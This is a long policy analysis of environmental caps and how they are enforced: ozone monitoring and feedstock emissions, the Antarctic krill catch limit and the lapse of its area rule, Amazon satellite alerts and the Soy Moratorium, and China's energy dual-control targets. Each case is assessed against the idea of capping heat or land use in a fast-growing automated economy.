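Detection may be getting harder. In Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026), the UN's World Meteorological Organization warns that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery. Despite the ozone treaty's good record of success, its members have not stayed interested in paying for monitoring. At their November 2026 meeting, according to the Ozone Secretariat, they discussed new stations for poorly covered regions but could not agree on how to run them,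 or on measures against illegal trade. Emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, still exceed what countries report, and members responded by encouraging voluntary data sharing and asking for more analysis.

### A slow recovery and a growing exemption

Ozone-depleting substances in the air over Antarctica peaked around 2000. They have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, nearly 80 years after the treaty was signed. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

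The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of this trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole among the smallest in recent decades, with a peak ozone loss more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average. NOAA (2026) reports that the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, averaging 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. Weather caused the difference, as an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica kept the air cold in 2026. The hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels. A trigger rule based on the size of the hole might have relaxed the limits in 2025 and tightened them a year later, even though the levels of these chemicals hardly changed. The concentration of chlorine in the air would be a steadier measure, and production figures would give an earlier warning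 than either.

An exemption for feedstocks, the ozone-depleting substances that chemical companies convert into other products, could also delay the recovery. Reimann, Western and colleagues explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that the treaty does not restrict this use because governments assumed that only 0.5% of the material would escape. Governments also expected the use to decline. Instead, it grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% of the material now escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Emissions are therefore about 19 times what they would have been if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5% had escaped.

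Reimann and colleagues estimate that at current rates these emissions will delay recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. That is much later than the 2040 date for most of the world, probably because it refers to the level of the chemicals rather than the ozone itself. Members know about the problem but have been slow to deal with it. At their November 2025 meeting, they postponed their decisions on feedstocks (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

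Feedstock use took 24 years to grow by 163%. In an economy that doubled every year, the same growth would take 17 months. Exempting a fixed percentage of output from a cap on such an economy is therefore risky, because the exempt amount grows as fast as output. Exempting a fixed number of tonnes, or watts for heat, would avoid this problem.

### Conditions an automated economy would lack

The most important advantage in the ozone case was probably that people could give up CFCs and keep nearly everything CFCs had given them. Spray cans work with butane, and refrigerators run on other gases, so the cap could go to zero while the number of refrigerators kept rising. Machines cannot avoid giving off heat, and solar power, which adds less of it, takes up land. Buildings can go higher and mines deeper, but a growing economy has no substitute for land. A cap on heat or land use would eventually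 restrict how much physical industry there could be on Earth, which governments have never asked of anyone.

A cap on heat or land would face opposition from more companies than the limits on CFCs did. DuPont, the American chemical company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they were a small part of its business. It resisted limits for years, then supported an international agreement in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. By then it could expect to sell the replacements. A cap on heat or land would regulate every manufacturer, and most would have no replacement to sell. The Multilateral Fund could cover the cost of switching from CFCs for a few hundred million dollars a year, but compensation for growth forgone under a cap on heat or land would equal a large part of the economy.

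CFC output fell temporarily in the 1970s, before any treaty, because households could refuse to buy spray cans. An automated economy might not see a similar drop. In Critch's production web, companies sell mostly to one another, so a consumer boycott would barely affect them.

CFCs are also unusually easy to track. They have no significant natural source, so an unexpected rise in the air almost certainly means somebody is making or releasing them. Heat from a hidden reactor cannot be distinguished from other heat once it has spread through the atmosphere. Inspectors can see cleared land in satellite images, but they may not know whether a company cleared it illegally or a fire did.

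AI might find and test safer substitutes in months, where chemical companies in the 1980s took years, and it could compare emissions reports with atmospheric data every day. With such help, the two years between the discovery of the ozone hole and the treaty might have been enough to replace CFCs as well. The gases already in the atmosphere would still have taken decades to clear.

The ozone layer repairs itself as the chlorine disappears, because sunlight constantly makes new ozone from ordinary oxygen. A tropical forest replaced by factories could not regrow until people removed the factories, and any species that lived only there would be extinct.

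## Antarctic krill: a catch limit set decades before it was reached

The rules for Antarctic krill fishing have included a threshold of 620,000 tonnes a year since 1991, but the fleet did not catch that much until 2025. By contrast, governments agreed the ozone treaty only after damage to the ozone layer had begun. By 2025 governments were deadlocked on almost every question about krill, but the overall limit still held, and the fishery closed four months early. A related rule that spread the catch over a wide area had an expiry date and lapsed in 2024.

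Krill are small, shrimp-like animals that gather in enormous swarms and are eaten by whales, penguins, seals and seabirds. Ships process them on board into meal and oil, mainly for fish farms, according to De Augustinis' *China and Norway push to increase krill harvests around Antarctica* (2026). Growing commercial interest in krill led governments to set up the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) in 1982. Its members, 26 countries and the European Union, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new measure, according to Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026). CCAMLR is supposed to take a precautionary approach, acting on the information available instead of waiting for all of it, according to ASOC's *Revisiting CCAMLR's Approach to Management* (2022), a collection of papers from a coalition of conservation groups.

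### Where the numbers came from

Nearly all krill fishing takes place in Area 48, in the Atlantic sector of the Southern Ocean. To calculate how much the fleet can safely take there, scientists simulate the krill population over 20 years, many times over, with random variation in the starting stock and in the number of young krill that survive. CCAMLR (2025) describes how they then find two harvest rates, each a fraction of the unfished stock that the fleet could take every year. At the rate γ₁, the spawning stock has a 10% chance of falling below 20% of its unfished level at some point in the 20 years. At the rate γ₂, the median stock at the end is 75% of its unfished level. The lower rate sets the limit:

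catch limit = min(γ₁, γ₂) × B₀

where B₀ is the estimated unfished stock. Managers of most fisheries let stocks fall well below 75%, but here the extra krill are food for predators. With an estimated 60.3 million tonnes of krill, the present limit of 5.61 million tonnes implies a harvest rate of about 9% a year.

The first rule may be impossible to satisfy at any catch level. As one of CCAMLR's working groups noted in 2010, krill numbers vary so much that the stock may have more than a 10% chance of falling below the 20% line even without fishing.

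Officials calculated the 620,000-tonne figure by adding together the largest yearly catch on record in each part of Area 48, without regard to the size of the stock. Corrections to the old records would now make the sum 676,303 tonnes, but members have never changed the figure, though they have revised the overall limit three times.

| Year | Overall limit, million tonnes | What happened at 620,000 tonnes |
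|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1.5 | Members had to set limits for smaller areas |
| 2000 | 4.0 | The same, for still smaller areas |
| 2007 | 3.47 | Fishing had to stop until members divided up the overall limit |
| 2010 | 5.61 | The same |

The change in 2007 mattered more than any revision to the overall limit because it turned 620,000 tonnes, which CCAMLR still calls a "trigger level", into a preset cap. Under the earlier version, CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-01 (2006)* (2006), members would have had to negotiate the smaller limits once the catch passed that level. If they had failed, the fleet could apparently have kept fishing towards 4 million tonnes. Under the present version, CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-01 (2024)* (2024), the fleet must stay below 620,000 tonnes until members have agreed how to divide the overall limit.

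In 2009 members added the area rule. A study the year before had shown that fishing in a single area could have a significant impact, according to an interview in Polar Journal. Of the 620,000 tonnes, the fleet could take no more than 25% around the Antarctic Peninsula, 45% around the South Orkney Islands, 45% around South Georgia and 15% around the South Sandwich Islands. These shares add up to 130% so that ships could follow the krill from year to year.

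### Counting the catch

According to CCAMLR's report on the krill fishery, ships report their catch for every five-day period within two days of its end, and officials use the reports to decide when to close the fishery. They essentially divide the remaining quota by the recent daily catch. At the end of June 2025, the fleet had about 99,000 tonnes left. At June's rate of 2,800 tonnes a day, it would have reached the limit around 5 August. Catches rose to nearly 3,300 tonnes a day in July, and the fishery closed on 1 August.

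The latest report can miss up to a week of fishing, or about 23,000 tonnes at July's rate, so officials have to project the catch. They did this well in 2025, when the final catch of 624,918 tonnes exceeded the limit by less than 1%, or a day and a half of fishing.

Krill fishing is unusually easy to monitor. Only 12 ships fished for krill in 2025, all carried scientific observers whenever they fished, and nobody has reported any illegal fishing. Even so, the recorded catch is an estimate, because crews weigh the finished product and multiply by a conversion factor to get the weight of live krill. Scientists have worried about inconsistent conversion factors since 2008.

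This system would soon fail to stop a fleet that doubled its catching power every year, because the fleet would fill the quota in half the time it took the season before. The 2025 season lasted eight months. After five doublings, it would last less than eight days, and the fleet would have taken over nine-tenths of the quota by the time the first report was due. A year later, it would have taken nearly twice the quota by then. Officials would have to control the number of ships before the season instead of counting krill during it. CCAMLR already has part of such a system, since members must declare by 1 June which ships they intend to use in the season that starts on 1 December.

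### One limit held and the other lapsed

The total catch had doubled about every ten years since 2000, mostly because of Norwegian ships. When it reached the cap in 2025, ships had to stop fishing four months before the season ended. The following year they reached the cap again and stopped on 12 August, according to ORCA's *Antarctic krill fishery closes early for second year running* (2026). Members had not managed to agree on new krill rules, but the cap had no expiry date, so it stayed in force without their agreement.

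The area rule did. Members had called it an interim measure, and under CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-07 (2021)* (2021) it would "expire if agreement has not been reached" on an update or replacement. They extended it by a year in 2021, 2022 and 2023. In 2024 they could not agree on another extension, and from the next season the fleet could take the whole 620,000 tonnes wherever it liked. These are the catches, in tonnes, for the last season with the rule and the first without it:

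| Part of Area 48 | Limit under the area rule | 2024 catch | 2025 catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Peninsula | 155,000 | 164,641 | 359,266 |
| South Orkney Islands | 279,000 | 176,789 | 260,630 |
| South Georgia | 279,000 | 156,920 | 5,022 |
| South Sandwich Islands | 93,000 | 0 | 0 |

The Peninsula catch more than doubled in a single season. Sea ice and krill movements may have affected where ships fished, but CCAMLR's Scientific Committee concluded that so large a catch there would have been impossible under the old rule. From 2013 to 2024, the Peninsula catch stayed between 143,000 and 165,000 tonnes while the total catch more than doubled, so the area rule had clearly been limiting the catch there.

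Voluntary restraint did not replace the rule. According to CCAMLR's record of its October 2025 meeting, some members recalled that the industry's association had promised to keep spreading its catch as before, and that this had not happened. Chile said its own industry had left the Peninsula once the fleet's catch there reached 155,000 tonnes. But Chilean ships took only 3% of the year's total, and the Norwegian and Chinese ships that took most of it kept fishing.

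Members disagree about who was responsible for the lapse. At the same meeting the United States said that one member had blocked the renewal, and the Polar Journal interview identifies that member as China. China replied that no delegation had asked for the rule to expire, and that it had ended on terms everyone had agreed to. Both accounts can be true, because the area rule had an expiry date and renewing it required consensus. A single country could therefore end the rule by withholding its agreement once, whereas a country that wanted to abolish the overall cap would have to persuade every other member.

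### The push for a higher limit

In October 2025 Norway proposed raising the limit to nearly 1.2 million tonnes, according to Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs krill fishing rules* (2025). China also wants a larger catch. Both countries have been adding ships, although the present fleet can fill the quota in about eight months. De Augustinis reports that China went from four ships to five in 2025 and licensed a sixth in 2026, with help from state subsidies, while the Norwegian fleet planned a fourth. This investment makes sense mainly if the owners expect the cap to rise, and it gives them more reason to push for an increase.

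The scientific case for a higher limit is respectable. The Fish Site (2026) reports that the cap is about 11% of CCAMLR's precautionary limit and less than 1% of the roughly 63 million tonnes of krill that a 2019 survey found. The industry says it takes most of its Peninsula catch after 1 April and stays out of voluntary buffer zones. According to CCAMLR's monthly figures, about 86% of the 2025 Peninsula catch did come after that date. The UN's food agency rated every Antarctic stock it assessed as biologically sustainable, according to an industry statement in Aquaculture Asia Pacific's *Antarctic krill fishery set to close this week* (2026). Many CCAMLR members also accept that the best available science supports a limit of 668,101 tonnes for the Peninsula alone, more than four times the old Peninsula limit and nearly twice the 2025 catch there.

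Conservationists reply that the total is the wrong measure. Matthew Savoca, a whale researcher at Stanford University, told De Augustinis that the industry's 1% refers to an area roughly the size of Europe, but the ships fish at "two pinheads" within it. He compared this to harming only the populations of London and Paris. A penguin colony can go hungry beside a heavily fished strait even if krill are plentiful a thousand kilometres away. The 668,101-tonne figure also comes from a scheme that would divide the catch among smaller areas and seasons, so it does not mean ships could safely take that much from wherever krill are densest.

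China told the 2025 meeting that there was no evidence of harm from the lapse of the area rule. This is only weak reassurance, because the Scientific Committee had noted three years earlier that nobody had yet evaluated the impact of larger and more concentrated catches. Conservationists haven't proved harm either. Emperor penguins and Antarctic fur seals were both listed as endangered in April 2026, but climate change is reducing their food and habitat regardless of fishing. The committee advised that the overall cap alone is not precautionary and that members urgently need to spread the catch again. This seems to me the right reading of CCAMLR's own principles, under which members should act before the evidence is complete.

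Chile and Argentina first proposed a marine reserve around the Peninsula in 2017, and its supporters have used the cap as a bargaining tool. Chile told the 2025 meeting that it would accept a higher limit only together with the reserve. When other members rejected the new quota, China refused the reserve, according to Matts Johansen, who runs the Norwegian krill company Aker BioMarine. The next round of talks ended in Hobart on 30 October 2026 with neither a new reserve nor revised krill rules (Heilprin, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*, 2026). Key members plan to meet again before the 2027 session. The season that began on 1 December 2026 is the third with a cap on the total catch but no limit on where ships take it.

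### What stays in force when nobody agrees

The need for consensus makes existing arrangements hard to change. It has preserved the krill cap, but it has also preserved the shortage of marine reserves. *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026) reports that CCAMLR promised a network of reserves in 2009 and has created only two. The default therefore determines which countries have to make concessions. Countries that want to raise the overall cap must offer something in return, but once the area rule had lapsed, countries that wanted to spread the catch had to bargain for it.

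A reasonable argument for expiry dates is that they force governments to replace outdated rules. China made a version of this argument in 2025, when it called further renewal of the area rule a "pointless delay" that weakened the will to find something better. Three renewals had produced no replacement, but the two annual meetings since the rule expired haven't produced one either. A regular review would give governments an occasion to improve a rule while keeping it in force. Alternatively, a stricter rule could take effect when the old one expires. If the total krill limit had fallen by half whenever members failed to renew the area rule, the fishing nations would have had as much reason as anyone to renew it.

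A heat cap with a global total and regional limits could fail in the same way if only the regional limits expired. Putting both in one measure with no expiry date would prevent that.

A permanent cap can also be too low, and consensus makes it hard to correct. Holding the krill catch at 11% of the calculated safe limit deprives the world of some fish feed. If governments held an automated economy at 11% of its safe size, people would forgo 89% of what it could safely produce for as long as one country objected to raising the cap. A two-thirds vote, as in the ozone treaty, would prevent a single country from blocking the change, but it would also make it easier for a well-funded industry to get a cap raised. Governments could require a larger majority to raise the cap than to lower it.

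They would also have to agree on the cap early. When CCAMLR's members made 620,000 tonnes a firm ceiling in 2007, the fleet was catching about 105,000 tonnes, so nobody had to catch less. The catch took 18 years to grow sixfold and reach the ceiling. An industry that doubled every year would grow that much in two years and seven months.

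## The Amazon: satellite alerts compared with fixed limits on clearing

Forest clearing in the Brazilian Amazon is hard to police because inspectors have to watch farmers, ranchers and land grabbers across 4.2 million square kilometres. Brazil has long had fixed legal limits on how much forest people may clear, and since 2004 it has also used satellite alerts to show inspectors where clearing has just happened. Clearing fell by 84% between 2004 and 2012. It had almost tripled by 2021, although the satellites kept working, and has since dropped to the lowest level on record. These later swings seem to be mainly due to changes in how firmly the government enforced its rules.

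### From an alert to a seized tractor

Ibama, Brazil's federal environment agency, polices clearing in the Amazon. Until 2004 its officers relied mainly on their own intelligence and an anonymous hotline, and they often reached a clearing after the culprits had left, as Assunção, Gandour and Rocha explain in *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (2023). INPE, the country's space research institute, had measured clearing by satellite since 1988, but only once a year.

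DETER, the alert system that INPE started in 2004, compares recent images of the same place and marks spots where forest has disappeared. Its first satellite passed over every day, but could not detect anything through cloud or show details smaller than about 250 metres. INPE sent Ibama maps every two weeks at first, and every weekday from 2011. Ibama officers visit the marked spots. If they find illegal clearing, they can fine the offender, embargo the land so that nobody may farm it, and seize or destroy equipment.

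Officers need to arrive quickly because the harshest penalties depend on catching people in the act. Fines are the most common penalty, but Ibama collects few of them. Losing a tractor is an immediate and expensive loss, but owners rarely leave one behind once the clearing is finished.

Cloud over a municipality reduces the number of fines there about two months later, which suggests that an alert takes roughly that long to produce a fine. An activity that doubled every year would grow by only 12% in that time.

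However, this short delay leaves out the slowest stage. Officers can act on an alert because legislators decided years earlier what counts as illegal clearing, so DETER is a fast way of enforcing a preset limit. The government responded much more slowly, launching its action plan against clearing, which included DETER, 16 years after INPE's yearly measurements began. By then people had cleared more than 600,000 square kilometres, nearly 15% of the original forest.

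### Clouds as a natural experiment

Measuring the effect of enforcement is difficult because Ibama sends its officers where clearing is worst. A simple comparison of fines with clearing shows no relationship, just as a comparison of firefighters with fires might suggest that firefighters are useless. Assunção and colleagues needed something that changed the number of inspections without otherwise affecting clearing, and they used cloud. DETER issues no alerts for land under cloud, so fewer officers go there. The calculation has two steps:

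fines = β × cloud cover + controls

clearing a year later = δ × fines predicted from cloud cover + controls

The data cover 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016, and the controls include rainfall, temperature, crop prices and permanent differences between municipalities. When cloud hid an extra tenth of a municipality over the year, fines there fell by 5.6%, and clearing rose the following year. Increasing enforcement by half cuts clearing by an estimated 25%, though the margin of error on the main estimate gives a range of about 2% to 48%.

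This analysis could be misleading if cloud also affected farming directly. Assunção and colleagues checked for this in the years before DETER, when cloud could not have blocked any alerts, and found mostly no link between cloud and later clearing. They also found no link between a given year's clearing and the following year's cloud.

They then estimated that without any enforcement, people would have cleared 338,000 square kilometres from 2007 to 2016 instead of 69,500. By this estimate, enforcement saved almost 270,000 square kilometres, an area larger than the United Kingdom. With the weaker, less accurate enforcement of the years before DETER, people would have cleared 279,000, so most of the benefit came from sending more officers and sending them to the right places.

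The estimate of the total forest saved is probably too high. For it to be right, people would have had to clear an average of 34,000 square kilometres a year without enforcement, more than in any year since measurements began. The calculation also assumes that each fine has the same effect however few are issued. Climate Policy Initiative, the research group where Assunção and Gandour work, had earlier estimated a saving of 59,500 square kilometres over five years. But enforcement still looks cheap. The entire budgets of Ibama and INPE over the decade came to $6.85 billion, or $0.69 for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. If enforcement saved only a quarter as much forest, the cost would still be under $3 a tonne.

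In an earlier version of the study, *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon* (2019), Assunção and colleagues found no sign that clearing had shifted to neighbouring areas. They also found that farm output did not suffer where enforcement was stronger.

### Limits that landowners ignored

The Forest Code, Brazil's main law on private forests, requires landowners in the Amazon to keep 80% of their property as forest. They may clear the rest with a permit. The required share was 50% until 1996, when the government raised it after a record year of clearing. Despite the stricter limit, 2004 was the second-worst year for clearing since measurements began.

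Private properties and farming settlements cover about 1.3 million square kilometres of the Amazon, so a rule that owners leave 80% of their land uncleared would let them clear about 260,000 square kilometres. People have cleared roughly 800,000 square kilometres of the region. Some of that was legal under the old rule, and some was on public land where nobody may clear anything. But officials told Assunção and colleagues informally that more than 90% of clearing over two decades had been illegal.

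In 2017, Andrea Azevedo and colleagues reported on landowners in the Brazilian states of Pará and Mato Grosso who had entered their properties in an official register. Only 6% said they were restoring land they had cleared illegally. The authorities could use the register to identify who owned the land, but owners had little incentive to comply fully and risked little by breaking the law.

In 2012 Congress relaxed the Forest Code's requirements. Owners of smaller properties no longer had to replant forest they had cleared illegally before 22 July 2008, and larger owners got easier terms. Britaldo Soares-Filho and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the change cut the area landowners had to restore across Brazil by 58%, from 50 million hectares to 21 million. The revision left owners who had obeyed the law worse off than those who had broken it, and gave everyone some reason to expect another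 amnesty.

Fast growth would make another amnesty more likely. The 2012 law forgave clearing that was at least four years old. If the area of illegally cleared land doubled every year, only a sixteenth of it would have been cleared that long ago. The owners of the rest would have a strong interest in a later cutoff date, and plenty of money to campaign for one.

Protected land has a better record than private land. Nature reserves and indigenous territories cover just over half of the Amazon but accounted for only 13% of clearing in June 2026, according to *Sistema de Alerta de Desmatamento* (2026), a bulletin from Imazon, a Brazilian institute with its own satellite monitoring. Indigenous territories accounted for 1%. This is partly because much protected land is remote. However, Assunção and colleagues note that governments have also created reserves where clearing was heavy, so remoteness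 is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

### The Soy Moratorium

The Soy Moratorium relied on buyers as well as inspectors. In 2006, under pressure from environmental groups and foreign customers, the major grain traders agreed not to buy soy from newly cleared Amazon land. A farmer who cleared forest after the cut-off date, later set at July 2008, and planted soy there could not sell it to these traders, even if the government had permitted the clearing. The traders could check for new clearing by comparing an old satellite image with a new one, without working out what share of each property was still forest.

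Soy farmers complied with the moratorium more than with the Forest Code. Holly Gibbs and colleagues found in 2015 that nearly 30% of new soy fields in the Amazon replaced forest in the two years before the moratorium, compared with about 1% by 2014. They also counted at least 627 soy farms in Mato Grosso that had broken the Forest Code during the moratorium, while traders had excluded only 115 for breaking the moratorium. The difference is partly due to a gap in the agreement, which let farmers clear forest for cattle and still sell soy from their older fields.

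The moratorium cut clearing in the areas most at risk by 35% over its first decade, according to a July 2026 study in *Science* (cited in Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*). Between 2009 and 2022, clearing fell by 69% in the monitored municipalities while the Amazon's soy area grew by 344% (Gonçalves, 2026, *Fim da Moratória da Soja pode acelerar desmatamento na Amazônia*). Growers could expand onto old cattle pasture, which covers most of the cleared land. An industry that doubled every year would grow that much in 26 months and would soon run out of pasture.

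Some of the clearing moved elsewhere. A rancher who sold pasture to a soy grower could use the money to clear forest for cattle, and soy growers could expand outside the Amazon. Nelson Villoria and colleagues estimated in 2022 that clearing elsewhere in Brazil cancels 43% to 50% of the forest saved by soy-buying rules of this kind. This is consistent with the finding that enforcement caused no spillover, because Ibama can punish clearing for any purpose, and Assunção and colleagues looked only at neighbouring areas. The estimate suggests that a cap on land use should cover every industry and a wide area.

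Soy growers objected that the traders had imposed a rule stricter than the law. Mato Grosso and other states passed laws to withdraw tax breaks from companies that took part. *STF julga regra que tirou tradings com R$ 4,7 bilhões da Moratória* (Machado da Costa, 2026) values the tax breaks at stake at 4.7 billion reais. In August 2025 the national competition authority ordered the traders to suspend the agreement while it investigated them as a possible cartel, but a court soon blocked the order. *Sustainable soy* (Chandrasekhar, 2026) reports that the investigation was still open in February 2026. By then the major traders had withdrawn.

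In August 2026 the Supreme Court upheld both the moratorium and the state laws that penalize companies for joining it. It also ended every court and competition case about the agreement, according to Folhapress' *STF extingue todos os processos sobre Moratória da Soja na Justiça* (2026). Traders can therefore revive the moratorium if they accept losing the tax breaks, but Sá Pessoa notes that their association now refers to it in the past tense. Mato Grosso's soy growers have promised to fight any replacement.

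The *Science* study estimates that the end of the moratorium could cause 1.4 million hectares of extra clearing over ten years. That is an average of 1,400 square kilometres a year, equal to about two-fifths of all Amazon clearing in 2026. *Fim da Moratória da Soja pode ampliar destruição da Amazônia* (Cardoso, 2026) reports that researchers from WWF and Greenpeace, which both supported the moratorium, contributed to the study. Clearing reached a record low in the year the traders left, but that year's measurements ended in July, only about six months after they withdrew, which is too soon to judge the effect.

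### Why clearing fell, rose and fell again

These are INPE's figures for the area of Amazon forest cleared in each year ending in July, in square kilometres. The last figure is a preliminary estimate from INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2026 é de 3.335 km²* (2026).

| Year | Cleared | Year | Cleared | Year | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 27,772 | 2012 | 4,571 | 2020 | 10,851 |
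| 2005 | 19,014 | 2013 | 5,891 | 2021 | 13,038 |
| 2006 | 14,286 | 2014 | 5,012 | 2022 | 11,594 |
| 2007 | 11,651 | 2015 | 6,207 | 2023 | 9,064 |
| 2008 | 12,911 | 2016 | 7,893 | 2024 | 6,518 |
| 2009 | 7,464 | 2017 | 6,947 | 2025 | 5,731 |
| 2010 | 7,000 | 2018 | 7,536 | 2026 | 3,335 |
| 2011 | 6,418 | 2019 | 10,129 | | |

Several things contributed to the fall in clearing up to 2012. It dropped by almost a third in the year to July 2005, while DETER was still experimental, and had halved by the time the Soy Moratorium began. Lower soy and beef prices helped in those early years. The government also created large new reserves and concentrated inspections on the municipalities with the most clearing. From 2008, banks had to check that borrowers in the Amazon complied with environmental rules before lending. The cloud study separates the effect of enforcement from most of these other changes.

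Clearing rose slowly after 2012 and sharply after Jair Bolsonaro became president in January 2019. His government weakened enforcement and dismissed INPE's director in a dispute over the clearing figures. Climate Policy Initiative (2019) warned that a proposed 50% cut in the budget for monitoring and enforcement could raise clearing by 45%. By 2021 clearing was 73% higher than in 2018. DETER issued alerts throughout, but alerts deter people only if officers act on them. Part of the rise may instead have come from landowners who cleared forest in the hope that a sympathetic government would legalize their claims.

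President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva returned to office in January 2023 and restored the controls. Clearing has since fallen by 71%, about the same proportion as in his first period in office. *Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon falls to its lowest year on record* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that clearing in the Cerrado, the savanna region next to the Amazon, is also at a record low. There is therefore no sign that clearing moved there from the Amazon.

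The quick measurements have proved a good guide to the slower, more accurate ones. INPE published the DETER total for the year to July 2026 a week after the year ended. The total was 2,874 square kilometres (Brandão, *Desmatamento na Amazônia cai 36,87% no último ano*, 2026), compared with the later estimate of 3,335. Cloud is also less of a problem than it was. Until 2024, cloud hid an average of 266,000 square kilometres from the yearly survey, but INPE now combines ordinary images with radar, which works through cloud (INPE, *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2025 é de 5.796 km2*, 2025).

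These figures omit a lot of damage. INPE counts forest as cleared only when people have removed all of it or damaged it so badly that the canopy is gone. EconoTimes' *Brazil Estimates Amazon Deforestation Fell 41.8% to a Record Low* (2026) cites a 2023 review estimating that fire, logging, drought and exposure at forest edges had degraded 38% of the remaining forest. A company could meet a cap on clearing and still degrade the forest around its site.

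### What robots would change

Clearing forest takes workers, roads and money. Christopher Barber and colleagues found in 2014 that nearly 95% of Amazon clearing lay within 5.5 kilometres of a road or one kilometre of a navigable river. In an automated economy, machines could do the work and build the roads. Owners who reinvested the machines' earnings would not need bank loans, so the lending rule of 2008 would no longer restrain them.

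If clearing doubled every year from its 2026 level, people would clear more in the next five years than they did in the past 22, and the rest of the forest would be gone in about nine years. Inspectors could still respond in time to each alert, but Ibama would have to double the number of inspections every year, which it could manage only by automating them too.

The penalties would also lose much of their effect. Officers may catch people in the act today because a large clearing can take weeks. If a fleet of machines cleared the land overnight, even an alert the next morning would be too late. Seizing machines would matter less once factories could replace them cheaply. The most reliable penalty would be an embargo on using the land, because nobody can move or hide it, but officers might have to shut down a factory to enforce one.

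A lapse in enforcement would do far more damage if clearing could double every year. Clearing was about 50% higher in 2022, Bolsonaro's last year in office, than in 2018. Had it doubled every year over that period, it would have been 16 times as high. A later government could restore inspections, but restoring the forest would take many decades at least.

### Choosing what to cap

A government that wanted to stay within the land boundary would still have to decide which clearings to forbid. A limit on the area cleared each year is the weakest option because the total loss keeps growing. A limit on the share of each property that can be cleared, as in the Forest Code, fixes a total. But it requires accurate property records, and an owner who has reached the limit can buy more forest and clear part of that too.

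A cut-off date is easier to check. If no forest may become farmland or industrial land after a certain date, any new clearing that a satellite detects is a violation unless it was natural or accidental. There are no yearly allowances to bargain over, and industry can grow on land that people have already cleared. But a cut-off also forbids very valuable uses of forest land, such as a mine for a scarce metal. A government could allow exceptions up to a fixed number of hectares.

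The government should announce the date only after it has passed. If the area cleared each year were doubling, a year's notice would let owners clear about as much as in all previous years combined, even without a rush to beat the deadline. The date should also be hard to change, because every later amnesty would reward owners who had cleared land in the hope of one.

None of these limits would work without inspectors. Inspections could keep up with a growing industry if companies paid a yearly fee for each hectare their machines occupy and the fee funded enforcement. The inspection budget would then double whenever industry's land use did, without a new vote each year.

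## China's energy targets: capping a fast-growing industrial economy

China has come closer than any other large country to capping the energy use of a fast-growing industrial economy. From 2016 the central government limited both the country's total energy use and the energy it used per unit of output. In 2021 some provinces shut factories to stay within these limits. The government has since exempted more and more energy from them, and its plan for 2026 to 2030 sets no limit on energy use.

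China's energy use rose from 1.5 billion tonnes of coal equivalent in 2000 to 5 billion in 2020, according to Meidan's *Policymaking and Energy Supply and Demand in China's Domestic Economy* (2022), testimony to a US congressional commission. A tonne of coal equivalent is about 29 gigajoules, the energy in a tonne of good coal. Energy use grew by just over 8% a year in the first decade, a rate that doubles it about every nine years. This is very fast for a large country, though slow compared with the growth of an automated economy.

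### How dual control works

China made energy intensity, the energy used per unit of GDP, a binding target in the five-year plan that began in 2006, and the next plan also urged a limit on total energy use, according to China Policy's *energy dual control scheme*. From 2016 the two targets formed a policy called "dual control". The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, divided the national targets among the provinces and checked their progress. Tsang (2022) explains in *Will China’s Power Crunch Shift Its Climate Policy?* that a poor result could damage an official's career. But before 2019 the targets were fairly easy and missing them had little consequence, according to Fastmarkets' *China’s recent electricity control is driven by green energy transition*.

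An intensity target is not a cap, because it lets energy use grow with the economy. If output grows by a factor G and intensity has to fall by a fraction r, energy use may grow by the factor

(1 − r) × G

The plan for 2016 to 2020 required a 15% cut in intensity and aimed for economic growth of at least 6.5% a year, so G was 1.37 and energy use could rise by 16%. That would take it from 4.3 billion tonnes to 5 billion, the same as the government's limit on total use. The limit therefore added a constraint only if the economy grew faster than planned. In an economy that doubled every year for five years, the same intensity target would let energy use grow 27-fold. Intensity would also be hard to measure, since GDP would mean so little.

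| Plan | Required cut in intensity | Actual cut | Limit on total, billion tonnes | Actual use, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12th (2011–2015) | 16% | 18% | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 13th (2016–2020) | 15% | 13.2% | 5.0 | just under 5.0 |
| 14th (2021–2025) | 13.5% | definition changed | none | 6.0 in 2024 |
| 15th (2026–2030) | none | | none | |

The 12th Five-Year Plan's total for energy use was more of a guideline than a cap, and China exceeded it despite meeting the intensity target. In 2020, it met the limit on total use but missed the intensity target (S&P Global, 2021). Slower growth during the pandemic helps to explain why it stayed within the limit. If the economy had grown by 6.5% a year as planned, the same efficiency gains would have left energy use about 2% over.

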